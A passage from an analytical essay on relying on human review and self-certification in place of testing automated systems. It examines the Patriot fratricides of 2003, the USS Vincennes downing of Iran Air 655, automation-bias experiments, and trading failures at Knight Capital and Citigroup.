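Accounts differ on what the officer intended. Hawley says he wanted only to prepare to fire, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. A press report preserved in the AI Incident Database says the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The official summary, as quoted by NBC News, says the staff had to launch quickly but describes an order to bring the battery to "launch status". This supports Hawley's account of the order, though perhaps not of the officer's intent. If the officer did mean to fire, the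 second look took place but failed to catch the false track. If he meant only to prepare, the standby arrangement caused the batteries to fire when he ordered them to get ready.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In the end, Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

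### Rare mistakes among thousands of friendly aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the invasion a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was defending, with eight clear successes and one probable one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

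That ratio makes even a very accurate classifier dangerous. Suppose a defence system wrongly fires on one friendly sortie in 20,000. Over 41,000 sorties, it will make about two such mistakes. If it also engages nine real missiles, two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, will be against friendly aircraft, as happened in 2003. Safeguard could have used a much worse classifier without shooting down any friendly aircraft, because there were none at the edge of space.

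Testers would need to track 60,000 friendly sorties without a mistake to claim, by the 3/n rule, an error rate below one in 20,000. A battery can track friendly aircraft in peacetime with no missiles loaded, so the Army could have gathered much of this evidence at modest cost. Some evidence already existed, because the coded query system had performed badly in many training exercises. The Defense Science Board said it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix the system.

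In 2003 Patriot's mission was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles. It had no general role in shooting down aircraft. Its authority was tightly limited on paper, but the computer classified the targets, so almost any aircraft could fall within those limits if the computer misclassified it as a missile.

The board also found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. An Army Research Laboratory team that included Hawley had reached similar conclusions in 2004. *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley's article in Armed Forces Journal, blames both the system's design and its use. The designers had automated every function they could and left operators to watch for mistakes, which people do badly. The crews then showed automation bias, the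 tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. The Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot's developers and users for their "blind faith in technology".

### Trust, procurement or complexity

Hawley argues that the Army trusted the software too readily and failed to see that supervising an automatic system is a different job from operating one by hand. This explains the loss of the Tornado, where a more suspicious crew might have waited, better than it explains the loss of the F/A-18. By then commanders distrusted the computer enough to put their launchers on standby, but they apparently had no good way to keep a battery ready for ballistic missiles and still require permission for each shot.

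Ding blames the way the military buys software. Officials set the requirements, contractors design and build the system, and soldiers try it near the end, when changing it is too expensive. He cites a study of military aviation accidents in which 70 to 90% of the decisions that affected safety were made at the concept stage. This would explain why known faults were still present during the war and why commanders had to improvise with the standby setting. *Machine Failing* applies the same theory to other accidents, including the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

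Dhahran only partly supports Ding's theory. The developers misjudged how long crews would run their batteries, but once they had the Israeli data, they released a correction in five days. The remaining delay came from transport and from a warning too vague to act on. The automatic mode fits his theory even less well, since Hawley and his colleagues had studied it before Patriot entered service, and the Army's guidance matched their conclusions.

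The sociologist Charles Perrow's work, which Scott Sagan later applied to nuclear weapons, suggests a bleaker explanation. Perrow argued that some accidents are "normal" in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, but tightly coupled systems need central control, and an organisation can't fully have both. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses the Patriot shootdowns as an example, and Hawley also calls them normal accidents.

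The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory best. Two radars interfered, a safety precaution combined badly with the automatic mode, and the interceptor happened to encounter an aircraft where the computer had predicted a missile. But "unavoidable" is too strong for the other failures. Ding points out that at Dhahran people understood the fault and had already written the fix. Testers had identified the mistake that killed the Tornado's crew. Perrow's theory can explain why complex weapons will have some accidents, but an institution is still responsible for an accident that its own testers had warned about.

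Other researchers object that some organisations run complex and dangerous systems with very few accidents, usually citing aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credit experienced staff who keep looking for small errors. Hawley agrees that this is possible but says Patriot units did not meet that standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017. More experienced crews would probably have helped, though Ding doubts they would have helped much, because the crews had so little time and such poor identification data.

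These explanations are compatible, and each accounts for part of what happened in 2003, but none fully explains how a mode that the Army had advised against became normal. Boeing expanded MCAS while the 737 MAX was still in development, when a regulator could at least have demanded a new assessment. Patriot's authority grew when the Army already had the system, and crews only had to change a setting. In Hawley's account, one apparently successful war was enough to displace the 1984 guidance without anyone having to produce new evidence, and the bad test results that followed did not reverse the change.

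### After the shootdowns

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the field, first responded to the F/A-18's loss by barring them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The Air Force still held that authority in 2017.

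Engineers later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which does what commanders had tried to do with standby. It keeps the launchers ready, but the battery fires only if an operator explicitly agrees. The Army also added more oversight to the chain of people who approve a shot, and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the computer's classifications.

Hawley wants to keep the automatic mode. If an enemy fires many ballistic missiles at once, operators who insist on approving every shot will be overwhelmed, and trusting the computer too little can also get people killed. He wants crews to learn when to rely on the computer, which takes several years of experience in the job.

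The Army has found better operator training harder to provide than new equipment. The laboratory tested a more demanding course with soldiers from a working Patriot unit, with good results. Units then bought more training devices, but the Army did not reorganise its teaching around the new method, and it kept moving operators to other jobs before they became expert. By 2011 the head of the Pentagon's test office had reported that Patriot needed more skill than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley wrote in 2017 that tests of new Patriot software were still producing mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

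## Human approval as a substitute for verification

With Patriot's Weapon Safe setting, the Army relies on an operator to catch the computer's mistakes. When other institutions can't show that a system is reliable enough on its own, they also put someone in a position to stop it, and then accept weaker evidence of its reliability.

Human review can reduce the amount of testing an automated system needs. Suppose a hospital uses software to choose drug doses and wants a dangerous dose to reach a patient less than once in 10,000 prescriptions. By the 3/n rule, the software alone would have to complete 30,000 prescriptions without a dangerous error to show this. But if a pharmacist reviews every prescription and catches nine in ten dangerous doses, the software can make dangerous errors ten times as often, and 3,000 prescriptions are enough to test it. The hospital can test the pharmacist by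 planting about 30 errors. If the pharmacist catches them all, the hospital can claim a miss rate below 10%.

This works only if the pharmacist catches nine in ten errors and isn't especially likely to miss the ones the software makes. A hospital that tests the software but only assumes the pharmacist catches errors reliably doesn't know how safe the two are together.

### What a reviewer needs

To catch the software's mistakes, the pharmacist needs enough time to look at each prescription and some information that doesn't come from the software, such as the patient's weight on the ward's own chart. The pharmacist also needs practice, because someone who no longer works out doses by hand may not notice a strange one. The hospital must let the pharmacist refuse a prescription, and must not punish them for delays that turn out to have been unnecessary.

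*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes cases where having people in charge of an automated system did not prevent harm. The British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 branch managers because of a faulty accounting system. Despite plenty of evidence that the software was wrong, the people relying on it found it easier to believe that hundreds of managers were thieves. In 2009, ice disrupted an Air France airliner's speed readings over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots then stalled the aircraft and it crashed. Many confusing alarms contributed, but critics also worried that years of relying on automation had eroded pilots' ability to take over in an emergency.

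Even a skilled reviewer catches fewer errors as the work speeds up and the errors become rarer. To catch an error, the pharmacist has to examine that particular prescription properly and then recognise what is wrong with it. If the chance of the first is *a* and the chance of the second, given the first, is *d*, the share of errors caught is *a* × *d*. Here is how that might work out over an eight-hour day in two hospitals:

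| | Small hospital | Large hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions a day | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time for each | 4.8 minutes | 29 seconds |
| Software's error rate | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of a proper examination (*a*) | 95% | 30% |
| Chance of recognising the error (*d*) | 90% | 40% |
| Share of errors caught | 86% | 12% |
| Errors missed a day | 0.29 | 0.88 |

The values of *a* and *d* are guesses, chosen to show the effect. A patient in the large hospital is still safer because its software is much better. But the pharmacist there adds very little protection, and three times as many dangerous doses get through each day. If the large hospital had accepted its software assuming that the pharmacist would catch 90% of errors, it would have underestimated the number of dangerous doses getting through by a factor of almost nine.

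There is evidence that attention falls in this way. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors when an aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. After 900 good prescriptions in a row, a pharmacist has learned to expect no errors. Tesla's president had a similar experience in 2016 when he tried the company's Autopilot, which drivers are supposed to supervise. He wrote that he had become so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

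### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar to computers and anti-aircraft missiles. Seven minutes after take-off, the cruiser shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

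Aegis recorded its own data and the buttons its operators pressed, so investigators could compare the data with what the crew had reported. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found large differences:

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | A civilian code | A military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used |
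| Altitude | Climbing, and near 13,000 feet at launch | Descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airliner corridor | Off the usual line and turning to attack |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the equipment he used to query its identity didn't follow it. For almost 90 seconds, the equipment stayed set to receive replies from around the airport, where a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. The operator announced an F-14, and somebody put that label on the large screens the captain was watching.

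Those screens could not show live altitude, which appeared only on the small readouts at individual consoles. As the airliner came within about 15 miles, one operator began reporting that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. The officer advising the captain on air threats could have checked the readout in front of him, but he passed the reports on, and later said, "I had no reason to doubt them." Another officer had stood up and called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge the warning.

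Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that on the gunboats and a jammed gun. He did use his power to refuse when he held off at 20 miles, the range at which he had planned to fire. But the aircraft kept coming and didn't answer his warnings, and he fired when it was about ten miles away. Several people had told him it was hostile, but they had all been listening to the same reports.

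The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress had led the crew to unknowingly distort the system's data. They called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people who expect an attack fit new information to that expectation. They also thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone. They recommended no punishment. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed that Rogers had acted reasonably, but he wanted the displays improved. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the changes announced that August included modified displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

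### Disputes over the inquiry

The finding was convenient for the Navy, whose leaders had feared that the disaster would discredit Aegis, as Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported. Rochlin (1990) argued in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* that the investigators should have asked how such an advanced system left its crew so badly misinformed, rather than whether anyone was culpable. He pointed out that the crew of the USS Sides, a frigate with simpler equipment, tracked the same aircraft and judged it harmless. The comparison is a little unfair to the Vincennes, because the Sides was not in a gun battle and the airliner was not flying straight at it, but it does show that the more advanced equipment didn't lead to better judgement in this case.

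The captain of the Sides reached the right conclusion but never passed it on. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, says the captain assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own. He therefore deferred to a system whose display he couldn't see.

Cox, a Navy historian, also explains the reports of a descent differently. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474, then switched to the Sides' number for it, 4131, and reused 4474 for an American jet that was descending towards a distant aircraft carrier. Rogers asked about 4474, and his crew correctly told him that it was descending at 450 knots. The 1988 investigators ruled out one kind of confusion between tracks, but their timeline shows an operator calling up 4474 about two minutes before the launch, when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. If Cox is right, the system's design caused part of the error that the inquiry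 attributed to stress. His explanation doesn't account for the operator who kept reporting a descent, whose own console showed the airliner climbing.

The crew could not have identified the aircraft simply by trusting the computer. Aegis displayed a civilian code, which military aircraft can also send, and a steady climb, and somebody still had to work out what these meant. Kahn and her co-authors go too far when they say, in both of their recent papers, that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.

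Rogers was also partly responsible for having so little time. According to Cox, he had chased the gunboats into Iranian waters against standing orders, and other Navy officers blamed his aggressiveness for the position he was in.

### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents show that reviewers can fail but not how often they do. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) measured this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* by testing 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features. After five practice rounds, they had to identify ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some of the features hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice that the researchers said came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described each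 adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was 20% among those who knew least about AI, 25% among those with a moderate background in it, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Skill at the task made a similar difference. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. The description of the testing mattered much less, adding under two percentage points.

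These figures show how often people defer to an adviser, not how often it misleads them, because half of the advice was correct. The 2026 study separates the two. In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the answer against a guide, members of the public changed their answers to match wrong AI advice about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%, after statistical adjustment for differences such as age and sex. The 95% intervals, 15 to 21% and 4 to 12%, don't overlap.

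This is the best evidence so far that soldiers may supervise AI better than civilians, although many scholars had feared the opposite. Military education may explain this, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing, and so had good reason to take advice. The researchers also adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

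The study also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of rounds. These figures are hard to interpret because many of the "rejections" were probably people keeping an answer that the AI had agreed with. The researchers say they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, which left 1,592 for the public. But 702 people playing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine possible conditions, would get AI advice in only about 1,560 rounds, including those in which the AI agreed with them.

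Some of the findings conflict. Knowledge of AI clearly affected how often people deferred to it in the 2023 study, but had no detectable effect on whether they followed wrong advice in the 2026 study. The later result fits poorly with the suggestion that West Point's AI teaching protected the cadets. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but the young, educated members of the public hardly responded to that description.

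Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin see the cadets' response as well-judged trust. In real life it might be, but in the experiment the adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other one. The cadets were relying on a claim that somebody else had done the testing. This is a problem when an institution uses human approval to make up for missing tests, because the person approving may assume that the tests took place.

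In both experiments, participants had only ten rounds with an adviser that was wrong half the time, so they couldn't grow complacent over months of correct advice, as the large hospital's pharmacist would. The experiments also couldn't measure how often people fail to act when a system gives no warning. Errors could therefore be more common in real use than these results suggest.

Surveys have found that military people can be sceptical of AI. Among the cadets, those who disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by seven percentage points, while the public agreed by a margin of 27. The cadets worried more than the public about AI's dangers but also found it more exciting. Earlier surveys within the American military by Paul Lushenko, one of them with Robert Sparrow, found respondents who trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about how to use and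 oversee it. These opinions are encouraging, but the Army that teaches these cadets also trained the Patriot crews of 2003 to trust their computer. Soldiers' opinions of AI in the classroom may matter less than the procedures of the units they join.

### How the Navy and the Army supervise similar machines

Patriot and Aegis both have semi-automatic and automatic modes, and their crews can also identify targets themselves. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare how the US Army and Navy use these options.

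The Navy has several qualified sailors identify an aircraft, even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. Its training material warns that the identification equipment may be faulty and makes the crew responsible. The Army's 2002 guidance for Patriot made automatic engagement the default, reversing its 1984 advice. Critics said the Army's training relied on rote drills. An operator who has learned only to approve what the computer proposes adds little to the system. One researcher says that a semi-automatic system with a badly trained crew is "de facto a fully automated system".

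The comparison shows that an institution can strengthen or weaken supervision without changing the machine. It doesn't show that the Navy's approach is safer, because the two systems do different jobs and a few accidents can't establish a failure rate for either. The Navy manual that the Georgetown researchers quote dates from 1991, after the shootdown, so it doesn't show how the Navy had trained the Vincennes's crew. Under the same manual, if time is short and an aircraft doesn't send the right signal, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following that rule might distrust its equipment and still shoot down an airliner.

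Adding people doesn't help much if they all depend on the same source. The Vincennes had a roomful of trained sailors, and one mistaken announcement of an F-14 influenced most of them. An officer assigned only to read the airliner's altitude from a console and report it directly to Captain Rogers would have been a better check than several more people listening to the same reports.

### When a person is a real safeguard

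People can supply knowledge that a system's designers never gave it. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. On the Sides, sailors guessed that the aircraft was taking pilgrims to Mecca. Neither judgement depended on better sensors. The strongest reason to keep a person involved is that people can sometimes cope with situations no tester thought of.

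Supervision works best when stopping is safe. A pharmacist can usually hold a prescription for an hour while someone calls the doctor. Rogers thought he might lose his ship if he waited, because an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. Intervening can also cause harm. In June 1988 another American warship kept challenging a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and nearly collided with another airliner.

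A reviewer with too much to check can catch more errors by carefully checking only the riskiest cases. Suppose the large hospital could identify the 100 riskiest prescriptions each day, and these contained 80% of the dangerous errors. The pharmacist would have almost five minutes for each and, at the small hospital's rate, would catch 86% of those errors, or about 68% of the total, compared with 12% before. But the hospital can learn which prescriptions are risky only by studying how its software fails. Human review therefore still requires evidence about the machine, and a rule that people must exercise judgement, such as the Pentagon's rule for autonomous weapons, doesn't provide that evidence.

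An institution can also test its reviewers, which is often much easier than proving that software almost never fails. The Department of Defense inquiry recommended something similar. In live missile exercises, some target drones would fly like airliners and send civilian codes, close to others that simulated an attack. For a fair test, the crew would need to be as busy as the Vincennes's crew and not know which drones were which. If the crew spared all 30 airliner-like drones, the Navy could claim only that the crew would wrongly fire on fewer than one in ten. But if the crew shot down even two or three, the Navy would have learned before anyone died that it couldn't rely on them to protect airliners.

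## Automated trading: firms that check their own systems

Automated trading systems can send hundreds of orders a second, so nobody can approve each one. Regulators rely instead on self-certification, in which the firm that builds or runs a system attests to its safety and the regulator checks the attestation. Boeing employees reviewed parts of the 737 MAX for the FAA under a similar arrangement. Trading firms must also install automatic limits on what their systems can do.

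### From algorithm to exchange

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell a million shares. Offering them all at once would push the price down, so the fund's broker uses an algorithm to sell them in small pieces. Traders call the whole sale the parent order and the pieces child orders. A typical sale goes through four steps:

1. A trader enters the parent order in an order management system, which compares it with the broker's limits on size and price.
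2. An algorithm decides how much to sell and when, and creates the child orders.
3. A router sends each child order to an exchange.
4. The exchange matches it with a buyer's order. The exchange may reject an order that is too large, or pause trading if prices move too fast.

A check at the first step covers only the parent order. If the router later sends the same child order a thousand times, only a check between the router and the exchange, or at the exchange itself, can stop it.

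In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, made brokers responsible for everything they send to an exchange. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) contains the rule, known as Rule 15c3-5 or the market access rule. It has three main requirements:

- Automatic controls must block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a pre-set credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, their size or repetition.
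- The firm must review how well its controls work at least once a year and document the review.
- The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

According to *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, firms test their own controls, and the chief executive's certificate is based on those tests. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* reports an SEC estimate that about 500 firms each spend 160 hours a year complying, or about four weeks of one person's time.

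The American rule concentrates on limits, while the European Union also regulates how firms test their algorithms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to set out its methods for developing and testing an algorithm before it deploys or substantially changes one. The firm must also check that the algorithm works properly with the exchange's system, and be able to cancel all its orders at once. Every year it must assess itself and write a validation report, which its own auditors check and its senior managers approve. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU. The Dutch regulator, the AFM, gives firms a self-assessment form that goes through the regulation article by article.

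The firm produces nearly all the evidence, and the regulator mostly examines documents. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed ten trading firms for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Its staff read each firm's latest self-assessment and validation report, asked for more data and held meetings. The review doesn't mention the regulator running any firm's algorithm or reading its code.

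Letting firms check their own systems makes sense for several reasons. A firm understands its software better than an inspector could, may change it so often that an outside test would soon be out of date, and has its own money at stake. But a regulator who reads a self-assessment learns mainly about the dangers the firm thought of.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital had a strong motive to check its software. In 2012 it handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, and one morning of faulty trading could cost it more than it could afford. The fullest account of its failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

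The trouble began with Power Peg, a function in Knight's order router. Power Peg sent child orders while a counter added up the shares traded, and it stopped when the counter showed that the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if activated, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely.

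In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once activated Power Peg. Setting the flag to "yes" would start the new function on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server with the old code.

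The router ran on eight servers. Knight sensibly installed the new code on a few at a time from 27 July, but a technician missed one server. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when Knight's system began sending staff automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

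After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but Power Peg started on the eighth and sent child orders without stopping. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, and the flag then activated Power Peg on those too.

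In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. Knight also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. By then Knight had merged with another trading firm.

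An enforced limit could have made this a minor incident. The unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Knight relied on people watching a screen that didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. If the positions grew steadily to their final total of $6.65 billion, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Even a $200 million limit, if enforced, would have stopped the router within a minute and a half, with losses of about $14 million if those also grew steadily.

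Knight had assessed its controls when the market access rule came into force in 2011 and concluded that they complied. But its staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 eight senior employees vouched for the firm's compliance, and the chief executive signed the annual certificate. Because of a drafting error, which the chief executive didn't notice, the document certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

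Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote prices on Monday morning, much as test data had reached NORAD's live warning display in 1979. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It corrected the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could also send orders by mistake.

Knight's answers to the four questions are poor:

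1. **Did anyone gather evidence before delegation?** Knight gathered some about its controls, but none about the altered Power Peg.
2. **Did the evidence cover the real conditions of use?** No. Nobody tested what the reused flag would do on a server that still had the old code.
3. **Could a bad result have stopped the handover?** In principle, Knight could have postponed the launch, but the 97 emails went to people who had no instructions to act on them.
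4. **Did the authority stay within what the institution had checked?** No. A router that should have filled 212 small orders was able to trade billions of dollars' worth of shares.

Power Peg started trading because a technician missed a server, not because anyone at Knight chose to give it this authority. In the other two cases people made that choice: Boeing expanded MCAS, and Army crews switched Patriot to automatic.

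Knight's failure is some evidence against the argument that firms will check carefully if regulators make them pay for their own mistakes. Knight bore most of the loss itself, and the SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented it. But Knight was one firm among about 500, so its case can't show how common such neglect was, and its losses gave the others a good reason to check their own routers.

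### The flash crash

Knight could have found its fault by examining its own software, but the flash crash of 6 May 2010 arose from the way many firms' programs reacted to one another.

The official report by the SEC and the futures regulator traces the crash to a mutual fund group that wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. According to the report, as quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the group started an algorithm at 2:32 p.m. that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

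Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the algorithm would aim to sell about 4,500 in the next. If the traders then resold those contracts to one another and volume doubled, the algorithm would aim to sell about 9,000, even with no new buyers.

The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, buyers' outstanding orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices steadied when it resumed. By 3:08 the contract's price was almost back to where it had started.

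Kirilenko and his co-authors had records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. They found that the fastest traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. An inspector who had studied a fast trader's program on 5 May would have seen much the same behaviour as during the crash.

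A careful reviewer might have objected to an algorithm that ignored the price. It was reliable in the narrow sense that it sold as instructed, but it was not trustworthy. But testing it alone could not have shown how far prices would fall, because that depended on when everyone else stopped buying. Replaying an earlier day's trading wouldn't have helped much either, because recorded prices don't respond to new orders.

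Researchers still disagree about the mutual fund group's part in the crash. The data firm Nanex argued that the group's algorithm never submitted orders for immediate sale, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half its orders were for immediate sale.

### Citigroup's known weaknesses

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index. This created an order for $444 billion. The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the firm's two British regulators, reported in its *Final Notice* (2024) that a data feed had failed, so the system used a price of −1 for each unit. The trader checked a box that showed −58 million, saw the expected number and pressed "Execute".

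A window then appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could dismiss all of them without reading the rest. The warning about the order's total value was at the bottom, and it said only that the system could not find the value because market data was missing.

Citigroup's limits stopped most of the order but not all of it:

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
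| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
| Order the trader created | $444 billion |
| Orders that got past the first set of limits | $196 billion |
| Orders that the trading algorithm's controls then suspended | $163 billion |
| Shares sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The other British regulator, the FCA, puts the third figure at $189 billion. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes during the sale. Citigroup's New York desk had limited the total value of an order for about nine years. That limit would have blocked the whole sale, but the London desk did not have one. The team that normally watched for oversized orders was on holiday, and its stand-in did not act on 284 alerts. Another team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had found the mistake and cancelled the order.

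Unlike Knight, which had wrongly concluded that its controls were adequate, Citigroup knew that its own were weak. The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's controls since 2018. Citigroup's internal auditors rated 79% of the controls they tested on the desk concerned as effective in 2018, but only 61% in 2020. In March 2021, in a self-assessment the regulator had requested, Citigroup reported weaknesses on all 11 issues the regulator had raised and listed 59 repairs.

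Two months later, a Citigroup system sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single share. Programmers had switched off one check because another system already performed it, and a bug had disabled the control against duplicate orders. Staff at the exchange noticed the problem, but the system had generated more than a million orders by the time Citigroup stopped it.

In this case self-assessment did much of what regulators want from it. Citigroup found its faults, reported them and repaired most of them during those years, but it kept trading while it made the repairs. The regulator responded to bad results by demanding plans and progress reports, and did not require the firm to fix the important faults before it continued using its systems. There was a case for patience, since suspending a large trading firm can itself disrupt markets. The American military faced a similar difficulty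 when it left interceptors with a faulty kill vehicle in their silos.

The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time but had not tested how an order moved through all of them. It fined the firm £33.9 million and the FCA fined it £27.8 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Germany's regulator, BaFin (2024), fined a German subsidiary of Citigroup about €13 million.

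### The British review of 2025

The FCA's 2025 review is better evidence of ordinary practice, because it was not prompted by an accident. It covered ten firms of different sizes that trade with their own money, and its findings partly support the expectation that institutions with much to lose will check first. All ten had adequate automatic limits on their orders. Firms generally introduced new algorithms slowly, and some began with small live trades that staff watched closely. Many fully reviewed an established algorithm before using it in a new market, a step the Army skipped when it carried Patriot's automatic mode from one war to the next.

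The FCA found the testing itself more uneven. Some firms simulated too narrow a range of market conditions, and some had out-of-date policies or unclear procedures for deploying algorithms. Compliance staff at some firms understood too little about the algorithms to challenge the people who built them. Firms that used another company's algorithm relied on that company's simulations, and some had a poor understanding of how it had developed the software. A few self-assessments left out parts of the rules.

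The review does not include the number of firms with each problem, and it draws largely on the firms' own documents. It reports that self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018. Where the regulator wanted further progress, it sometimes asked firms to attest that they had made it, so in those cases it still relied on firms to certify themselves.

### Limiting the damage

Markets also protect themselves with damage limits, meaning caps, circuit breakers and off switches that bound the harm a faulty system can do. A damage limit reduces how much a firm has to prove about its software. Suppose a firm can afford to lose an average of $10 million a year to software faults:

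- If each fault could cost $460 million, the firm can afford no more than one every 46 years. By the 3/n rule, it would need 138 years without a fault to show that its software was good enough.
- If a cap holds each loss to $5 million, the firm can afford two faults a year. It would need only 18 months without one.

The comparison understates the danger of having no cap, because a single loss of $460 million might ruin the firm. The cap needs testing too, but it is much easier to test than the algorithm. A tester can send thousands of oversized orders and see whether any get through, without working out why an algorithm might produce them.

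Damage limits can still fail if nobody maintains them. One of Citigroup's controls suspended sales of a share if its price moved by more than 5%. Staff raised the threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and did not review it again until after the 2022 error.

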